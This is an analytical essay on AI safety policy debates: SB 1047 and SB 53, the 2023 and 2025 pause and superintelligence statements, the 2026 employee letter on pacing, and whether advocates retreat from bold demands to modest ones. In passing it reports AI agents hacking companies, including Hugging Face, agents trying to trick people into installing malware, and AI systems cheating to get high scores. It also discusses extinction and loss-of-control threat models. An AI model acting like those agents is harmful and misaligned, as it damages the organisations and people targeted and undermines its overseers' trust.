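Extinction would end economic growth. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, develops this thought in terms an accelerationist might accept. She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, and "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control. Postrel favours dynamism.

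Toner thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates anti-technology, since the advocates she knows are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. But she thinks some of their policies are stasist. Her examples include keeping the number of leading AI projects small, restricting access to dangerous models, and the brief campaign in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. She most strongly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Bostrom says that if one of them is a black ball that destroys civilization, protection would require ubiquitous global surveillance.

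After criticizing these solutions, Toner imagines safety advocates replying that dynamism "doesn't help you if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered", and she agrees. In her view, AI could end a dynamic future by killing people, taking control from them, or helping a few people seize and keep power. A society that avoided extinction by concentrating power on a massive scale would therefore not have succeeded either.

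"No growth after extinction" is close to a tautology, so the argument for any given measure depends almost entirely on a separate estimate of how likely extinction is and how much the measure would reduce that risk. Without that estimate, the claim could justify almost anything, including Bostrom's surveillance. Toner's condition about power helps limit what the claim can justify. She favours transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which give people information to act on, and independent audits, which make companies' promises more credible. She also values openly available models, with some caution before the release of the most advanced ones. But she admits she does not really have solutions, and her condition offers little guidance if only centralized control would keep people alive.

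### A bill with "innovation" in its name

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, assess before release whether a model could cause a catastrophe, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down.

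"Innovation and safety can go hand in hand," Wiener said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release. Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, wrote that it would not affect most startups and researchers, and that lawmakers did not have to choose between innovation and safety. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and whistleblower, predicting that the "stifling of AI progress" would not happen.

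These supporters said that the bill would not harm innovation, which is a weaker claim than that safety enables it. The provision most likely to help innovation directly was a subsidy, in the form of a planned public computing cluster. The case for the safety rules rested on preventing catastrophes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of the bill, opens with a statement by AI company employees who expected "unprecedented benefits" from AI and also warned of possible human extinction. But according to Lovely, Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors were far more concerned about catastrophes well short of extinction.

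Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would not want to build on a model that someone might shut down. If she was right, the bill's shutdown provision would have reduced trust. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* connected the bill to a wealthy movement that "has pushed to pause AI research". Some supporters, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, had signed the 2023 pause letter, but the bill did not call for a pause.

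The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. This is a good objection to the trust claim in general, because a safety law can reassure people more than it protects them.

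Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It became law in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to disclose how they manage severe risks, and Wiener presented it as putting their existing voluntary commitments into law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

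A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credited SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but found that California still needed better ways to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Disclosure now has support well outside the safety camp. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". *Trust but Verify* also notes striking advances in AI since the law passed, so disclosure has evidently not stifled the industry. Those advances don't show that disclosure helped the industry, and Kokotajlo's prediction about the stricter bill remains untested.

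In September 2026 Wiener asked for much more. He and the main legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on an externally verifiable way to pace development. Their statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), cites reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Wiener made the new demand openly and gave a new reason for it, though critics who suspected in 2024 that the bill was a first step towards a slowdown may feel vindicated. He and his colleagues did not justify the demand by arguing that innovation and safety go hand in hand, an argument that would not have supported it.

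### Which claim supports which demand

The table compares the five claims with five demands. Disclosure means companies must publish their safety plans and report incidents. Pacing only slows development, while a conditional pause halts some of it until a condition for lifting the pause is met. A permanent ban has no such condition. "Supports" means the claim gives a reason for the demand. "Compatible" means a person can hold both but needs some other reason for the demand. "Conflicts" means that meeting the demand would give up the progress promised in the claim.

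| | Disclosure | Testing before release | Pacing | Conditional pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Supports | Supports | Compatible | Compatible | Conflicts |
| **Backlash** | Supports | Supports | Supports | Compatible | Conflicts |
| **Engineering** | Supports | Supports | Compatible | Compatible | Conflicts |
| **Brakes** | Compatible | Supports | Supports | Compatible | Conflicts |
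| **Survival** | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports | Compatible |

Only the survival meaning supports a pause with few added assumptions. When Crawford posted *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter explained how his outlook could lead to a pause. If safety is easy and mistakes are mild, the commenter reasoned, developers should go ahead and watch for problems. But suppose the first ten ideas for making AI safe all fail, there is no safe way to test a system, and one mistake could doom humanity. Someone who wants to solve the problem might then try to halt progress until someone had worked out how. Crawford and the commenter both want safe AI but disagree about how hard it is to make, and they can't settle that from the history of seat belts.

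The trust claim hardly justifies a pause. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scanning program wants to know whether it works, and news that the government has halted the industry might well discourage it from buying. The backlash claim comes closer to justifying a pause, but a pause is itself the kind of setback that safety work is supposed to prevent under this claim, so its supporters would have to show that a pause would do less harm than the disaster it might prevent. Under the engineering and brakes claims, a pause makes sense only if developers cannot improve reliability and control while continuing to build more capable systems.

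The survival claim does not by itself support a permanent ban, because the danger might end when somebody learns to build the technology safely. A supporter of the ban has to add that nobody ever will, or that trying to find out is too risky. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone is still compatible with progress, since people could go on using existing AI and inventing other things. A permanent ban on all AI development would be much harder to describe as good for progress.

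Testing before release can be almost as mild as disclosure or almost as severe as a pause. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal in which a federal agency must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release it anyway if the agency misses a deadline. In the prepared text of her 2024 speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called for something far stricter, saying that nobody should release a system that governments could not certify as safe. She also said that the science of testing was not yet good enough. Applied strictly, her rule might have stopped new releases until the science improved.

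A speaker could easily equivocate here. "Safety breeds trust" is a reason to test AI and publish the results, but it does not show that governments should withhold every system they can't certify. Raimondo did not equivocate, because she gave a separate reason for that rule, that companies must not release models that endanger people. But a listener who accepted her rule because safety is good for business would have approved a possible halt based on an argument for testing.

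## What the pause letters and extinction warnings ask for

Only two of the four best-known public statements about the dangers of advanced AI call for a halt to any part of AI development. Both came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, which asked in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a one-sentence warning that proposes no policy. In the fourth, from 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown yet.

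### Six months without anything bigger than GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit.

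The letter has 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the early signers. The institute admitted there that someone had maliciously added false names before it improved its checks.

The signers called for a step back from the race to build ever-larger and less predictable models, not "a pause on AI development in general". Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and researchers would work on making those systems more accurate and trustworthy. Society would have a long "AI summer" in which to benefit from existing AI and adapt to it.

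The institute also used a version of the pro-growth argument. In its answers to questions about the letter, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. It wrote that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress". An accuser could therefore cite the institute as a sponsor that made both claims, even while replying to critics. But its first answer on the same page repeats the demand for a pause, so it did not retreat to the modest claim.

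No leading company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI kept extending GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. By the following spring, Google and Anthropic both had models that rivaled GPT-4. The letter was more successful as publicity, and according to the institute, UNESCO used it to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics.

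### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That is nearly the whole text. It doesn't call for a pause or a law, and it doesn't mention AI's benefits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as leading signers, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. About 350 people signed at first.

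Politicians quickly took up the extinction warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and in November governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Altman and Hassabis signed the warning and went on building more powerful models. No accelerationist seems to believe that either man wants to stop AI, as they would have to if signing showed such a wish.

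### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed up with a shorter and bolder text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the total has since passed 134,000. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signers including Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

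The statement's preamble says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The announcement adds that the signers want "secure innovation" in fields such as health and energy "rather than slowing down AI development". The prohibition's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the institute gives two definitions. The preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement requires only that it outperform them at "most". A developer could build a system that meets the announcement's definition well before building one that meets the preamble's.

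The announcement is also inconsistent about whether the proposal is a ban. Tegmark says that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He presumably has in mind something like drug approval, which requires clinical trials but isn't considered a ban on medicine. Tegmark's description is closer to the text, though, and an accuser could reasonably treat Russell's as a softer version for people alarmed by the word "prohibition".

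Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else, including people with no opinion, as opposed to a race. The poll also found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is better evidence for the statement.

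No government has enacted the prohibition, and the leading companies kept building. But in June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the company as the first leading lab to do so explicitly.

### The employees' request

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers work for the companies that build the most capable models. They fear that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter opens with the hope that AI will help create "a dramatically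 better future", and presents extra time as a way to realize AI's potential.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the day of the request that it was not a call to stop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* names two supporting nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Encode AI, formerly called Encode Justice, co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

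akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, contains 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half (533) worked at Anthropic, with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signers were a small minority of the staff at their companies, roughly one in ten at Anthropic and one in thirty at OpenAI, but they included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

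The letter calls for the option of deliberate pacing but leaves open whether to use it, so a signature reveals little about what a person wants. Many signers added comments, and their views differed widely. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that "we may never need" deliberate pacing, and that a badly designed version could do more harm than good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

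Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter's wording came from people who want more than it asks for. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on the letter clause by clause, and the blogger thezvi reproduced and answered his comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Soares suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" was "doing double duty", since the public would think of today's models hacking companies while signers could mean machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to stop. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, agreed that this part was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought the choice correct, because many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

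This is close to what accelerationists suspect, and it comes from the safety camp. Both men were inferring the drafters' intentions. But even if they were right, and "emerging risks" means only agents that break out and hack companies, the signers still have a good reason to want tools for slowing down, and they ask only for those tools. The ambiguity would matter if somebody later cited the 1,134 names in support of a halt.

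OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The 2023 pause letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to limit their growth, and had replied, "That point is now." More than three years later, OpenAI still wrote in its endorsement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

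Within days the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, offered ideas for American regulation. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the September backlash, was one of the signers. When company leaders then called for a slowdown, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and to any approval process that replaced product liability. He complained that the companies wanted favours, but he did not defend developing AI at full speed.

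After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, China's foreign ministry accused the companies of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. On September 26 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and added, "What they wanna do is stop our progress" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He was treating a request to slow down as a request to stop. Yet the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence by November.

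### MIRI and PauseAI

MIRI's leaders openly call for a halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's. Companies train modern AI systems without being able to specify what the systems will want, so Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with goals that leave no room for people. They want governments to agree to stop work towards superintelligence everywhere.

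Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME that month, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He said he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. This was far from a reassuring front. Soares likewise accepts that AI might cure ageing, but thinks it could far more easily wipe people out. He replied "bullshit" to the employees' phrase "to realize AI's potential".

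PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The halt would have no fixed term and would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Most existing AI, including specialised systems for tasks such as medical research, would stay legal.

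| | Signers | What would stop | Until when | AI's benefits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Pause Giant AI Experiments***, March 2023, Future of Life Institute | 31,810, including executives and professors | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | A long "AI summer" | No leading company paused |
| **Extinction statement**, May 2023, Center for AI Safety | About 350 at first, mainly AI scientists and executives | Nothing | No condition | Not mentioned | Politicians quoted it, and the companies kept building |
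| ***Statement on Superintelligence***, October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Over 134,000, including scientists, clergy and celebrities | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Health and prosperity from AI tools | No government enacted it |
| ***Pacing the Frontier***, July 2026, with Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | Nothing yet | No condition | "A dramatically better future" | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Trump rejected a slowdown |
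| **MIRI's position** | Not a petition | Work towards superintelligence, worldwide | Far better methods and understanding | Possible, but much less likely than extinction | No such agreement exists |
| **PauseAI's demand** | Not a petition | Training of the most powerful general-purpose systems | Known safe methods and democratic control | Most existing AI stays legal | No such treaty exists |

### How much a signature proves

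Accusers tend to treat everything in the table as one demand, but a warning is not a demand. Somebody who thinks AI might cause extinction could want a treaty, more research or better laboratory security. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's warning and built GPT-5. Critics may think that inconsistent or cynical, but a desire to stop AI can't explain why he did both.

Halting one class of AI system also differs from halting all AI, though the difference can shrink. In March 2023, the limit "more powerful than GPT-4" applied to future projects at a few companies. If that limit had stayed in place, nobody could have trained the models that were writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. A limit set at one product's capabilities covers more of the industry as the technology improves. The institute's later limit, set at superintelligence, avoids this problem if governments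 apply the stricter of its two definitions. Governments might also have to stop some work below that limit, because developers cannot always predict what a larger model will be able to do.

The length of a halt matters at least as much as its scope. Six months without larger models would have delayed some products and perhaps some medical discoveries. A halt with no end date could prevent them altogether, so its supporters need a much stronger argument. Critics who treat the 2023 letter as a call for an indefinite halt are arguing against a position that is easier to attack, and supporters of the 2025 statement make a similar substitution when they defend it by pointing out how short six months would be.

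### Conditions that nobody can meet

An accelerationist could accept all of this and still object that a halt is temporary only if someone can end it. Suppose a government forbids a technology until its makers prove that it will never cause a disaster. No experiment could prove this, so the ban would be permanent even if it was presented as temporary. The reader who told Jason Crawford that people who wait for a guarantee "will never proceed" had much the same worry. It is a good objection, and it does not depend on anyone's motives.

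The 2023 letter holds up fairly well because it gives the pause a length, though "at least" makes six months a minimum. The institute also conceded that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it did not say that the pause should last that long. The signers also wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that "their effects will be positive". That standard has no end date, and the inventors of the printing press could not have met it.

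The letter also calls for safety rules that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. As legal precedent, a footnote cites the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but their standard is only that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet that standard even though they kill over a million people a year. Developers could meet the weaker standard, if that is what the institute meant, but the letter's wording supports the stronger one.

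The objection is strongest against the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which does not specify who decides when a consensus exists or what evidence should produce one. The statement would bar developers from building a superintelligence to show that it is safe, so the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, and a sceptic can always answer that a superintelligence would behave differently. The demand for public buy-in is easier to meet, since votes and polls can measure public support. If the 64 percent in the institute's poll meant what they said, that support might well follow once the scientists agreed.

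The signers seem to disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end, even though they signed the same sentence. Bengio apparently hopes its terms can be met. He wants to "safely advance toward superintelligence" and thinks that scientists must first learn to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He describes a research programme, although hardly any useful technology would pass that test. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no evidence could satisfy the condition for lifting the prohibition.

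A footnote to the institute's 2023 letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as dangerous technologies that society has paused before, but some of these are poor examples of a pause. Few people would describe eugenics as paused, and most countries that banned human cloning still ban it. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is a better example because the American government suspended funding for some of it in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with a new review process.

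Germline editing is the closest parallel to the 2025 statement. An international summit in 2015 said that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The organisers of another summit in 2023 still considered it unacceptable. They may have been right, and the conditions may have been working as intended, but a similar pair of conditions would probably delay superintelligence for more than a year or two.

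The Center for AI Safety's warning doesn't call for a halt, so it has no condition for ending one. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't either, but its signers would need such a condition if a government ever used the tools they want. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. A regulator who keeps postponing that date has in effect imposed a ban. Vie McCoy, a signer from OpenAI, saw this danger and promised accelerationist followers to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates".

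Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI expect extinction from present methods, so sufficiently different methods could change their minds. Their colleague Rob Bensinger has said that they do not want humanity to go without AGI for ever. But the safety tests that companies now run would not satisfy them, and they have named no result that would. In practice, their halt could last for decades. PauseAI's condition, knowing how to build AI safely, is also vague. Developers might meet it if it requires a reasonable safety record, but they never will if it requires a guarantee.

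thezvi proposes something closer to a condition that developers could meet, in which a laboratory that fails a required safety test must stop training its most advanced models until it passes. Everyone would know who had to do what, but somebody first has to invent the right test. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, who signed the employees' letter, wrote that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well but not whether "it will keep behaving well when it matters". If that is true, an advocate may leave the condition vague because nobody yet knows how to make it precise. The accelerationist's objection still applies to the policy, since a halt that depends on an uninvented test could last indefinitely, but the vagueness is poor evidence that the advocate secretly wants an indefinite halt.

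## Whether the same people say both

A few prominent safety advocates have both asked for a pause and reassured people about innovation. Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter, and in 2024 both argued that a California safety bill would leave innovation intact. Many other advocates have made only one of the two claims, so an accuser has to check each person. The accuser must also show that an advocate who made both claims used the modest one to dodge an objection to the bold one.

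### Bengio and Marcus

Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of the AI industry's promises. When he signed the 2023 letter, he told Reuters that it wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right. In August 2024, he urged California's governor to sign the safety bill SB 1047, which legislators had just weakened. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he predicted that "innovation will continue just fine", that no major technology company would leave California, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would turn out to be wrong about the damage. He also quoted an email from Bengio, who wrote that passing the law would show that "you can continue having innovation while forcing some safety precautions".

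Like the bill's other supporters, both men promised only that the bill would not harm innovation. That promise isn't strictly the motte in the charge, though an accuser could reply that it reassures people worried about growth, as the motte would.

Bengio has called for both drastic and modest measures, but he did not retreat from one to the other under criticism. In March 2023 he was the first signatory of a letter asking for a pause. In an August 2024 email he wrote of "some safety precautions", and in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. In the email he was defending a bill that contained no pause, against people who said the bill would ruin the industry. It would have been a retreat if he had answered objections to the pause by saying that he only ever wanted some precautions. The 2025 statement also has a different target from the 2023 letter, and he gave his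 own reasons for signing it. Someone who knew only the 2024 email might well have been surprised by the 2025 signature, but he had not hidden his views.

Marcus is easier to judge because he wrote in the same post what he wanted next. He called SB 1047 "just a start" and asked for a comprehensive approach to other harms, including bias, disinformation and the loss of jobs. He hoped that passing the bill would make regulating AI seem normal. People who fear a slippery slope are right that he wanted the bill to lead to more regulation, but he didn't ask for a halt in the post. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws "could actually stifle AI development" and added that nobody should want that, which suggests he wasn't hoping to stifle it himself.

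The same post contains a better example of accusing someone of saying two things. Marcus complains that Sam Altman told the Senate he strongly favoured regulating AI while his team at OpenAI worked privately to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Altman might answer that he wanted a different kind of regulation, but the accusation concerns one named person and one subject, and a reader can check it. Bengio's accusers would need similar evidence, such as a record of him answering an objection to the pause by talking about SB 1047.

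### Name by name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is harder to defend than either man. That year he predicted that SB 1047 would not stifle AI progress. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since published proposals for pacing. A legislator who heard only his prediction about the bill would not have known how bad he expected things to get. But his extinction estimate is public, and he could be right about one bill's effect on the industry whatever he expects from superintelligence.

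Other people make both claims at once. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short text, both expressed hope for a much better future and asked for tools to slow AI down. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the American government gets involved. Jack Clark combined optimism and fear in one speech, as Amodei (2024) did in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Speakers who do this give up the main advantage of a motte, because a critic can see both claims and attack the bold one.

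Some people, at opposite ends of the debate, make only one of the two claims. Jason Crawford argues that safety is part of progress and opposes a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt and has never claimed that it would be good for business, so he can't be accused of retreating to the motte. *The Problem* (2024), by his colleagues at MIRI, argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause "an unprecedented catastrophe".

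Some people have changed their position. Senator Scott Wiener said in 2024 that innovation and safety could go together, and in September 2026 he asked AI companies to agree on a way to pace development. He has not withdrawn the earlier claim, so an accuser could reasonably count him among those who say both. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI and, as Alexander describes, left Google in 2023 to warn about them. Hinton did not sign that year's pause letter, because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on if Americans stopped. In 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Over those two years he moved towards the bold claim rather than retreating from it.

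Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has moved in the same direction from a much more distant starting position. He opposed SB 1047, but after the veto in 2024 he described the safety movement as broadly friendly to science and technology. This is useful evidence because he was then arguing against the movement and had no reason to flatter it. He also warned that it could become the anti-AI movement its opponents accused it of being if it allied itself with people who simply disliked AI. He now works for OpenAI, and Axios quotes him as writing that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", which is a warning rather than a demand for a halt.

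| Class | Person | On progress | On stopping or slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both, on separate occasions** | Yoshua Bengio | 2024: innovation can continue under SB 1047 | Signed the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement |
| | Gary Marcus | 2024: innovation "will continue just fine" under SB 1047 | Signed the 2023 pause letter |
| | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024: SB 1047 will not stifle AI progress | 2026: his organisation proposes ways to pace development |
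| **Both, in one text** | John Schulman | 2026: signed a letter that hopes for a "dramatically better future" | The same letter asks for tools to slow AI down |
| **Only one** | Jason Crawford | 2023: safety is part of progress | Opposes a pause |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Offers no reassurance about growth | Wants a worldwide halt, and refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little |
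| **Changed over time** | Scott Wiener | 2024: innovation and safety "can go hand in hand" | 2026: asks companies to agree on a way to pace development |
| | Geoffrey Hinton | Spent decades developing neural networks | Did not sign in 2023, signed the superintelligence statement in 2025 |

Eight people are enough to refute the claim that all safety advocates use a motte-and-bailey, but not to show that none do. These eight are also famous, write a lot and know that critics will quote them. If advocates do retreat to the modest claim, they probably do it in conversation, in a legislator's office or in an argument on social media, where few people record what the other side objected to.

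### When the movement is the speaker

Suppose ninety members of a movement want AI companies to test their products, and ten want a worldwide ban. One of the ten publishes an article demanding the ban. Critics object that a ban would lead to deaths, and several of the ninety reply, truthfully, that they only want testing. A month later, another of the ten demands a ban. Nobody has retreated from their position, but someone who thinks of "the AI safety movement" as a single speaker would see a motte-and-bailey. The moderates didn't need to coordinate with the radicals, because they were replying to criticism that seemed to include them.

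The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate human work, ran into this difficulty when they answered their critics. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) admitted that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", but chose to answer Yudkowsky as its "central figure". Most of their essay is about the lack of evidence in his book with Nate Soares, and it is fair enough as a review of that book. But refuting Yudkowsky does not answer people who want audits. Barnett and colleagues even agree with those people about a good deal, and much of what they say is close to Crawford's view. They think that developers make AI safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong, and they consider it plausible that AI systems will go on cheating to get high scores.

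Shackel's rule was that critics may treat people as one speaker if they declare adherence to the same doctrine. Safety advocates have made few such declarations. The closest is the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, which Bengio and Hinton signed alongside Altman, but it contains no policy proposal. Everyone who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, however, asked for a prohibition, so a critic may fairly quote it against any signer who later talks only about testing.

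Accusers can reply that formal declarations are irrelevant. The groups share donors, hire from the same circles and work on the same bills, so the moderates provide cover for the radicals whether or not they mean to. Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about sincere "Baptists" giving cover to bootleggers. The reply has some merit. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement and co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode also co-sponsored the bill, and later supported the employees' letter about pacing. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the institute behind both pause letters and has given money to MIRI.

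But Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round, so his money has supported both a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI and a company that sells it. Staff connections are just as mixed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can also support the same bill for very different reasons. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and so did SAG-AFTRA, a union of screen actors whose members were worried about studios copying their faces and voices. It would be hard to find a doctrine on which these people agree, but they had the bill in common, and its public text did not call for stopping AI.

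Even so, the claim about cover could be true, because it concerns effects rather than intentions. To support it, an accuser would need to show that people whom the moderates won over with talk of trust and innovation went on to support a halt. The best evidence so far is probably Wiener, who passed a disclosure law and later asked for pacing. But he cited hacking by AI agents, which would have been a reason for pacing even if nobody had said that safety was good for innovation.

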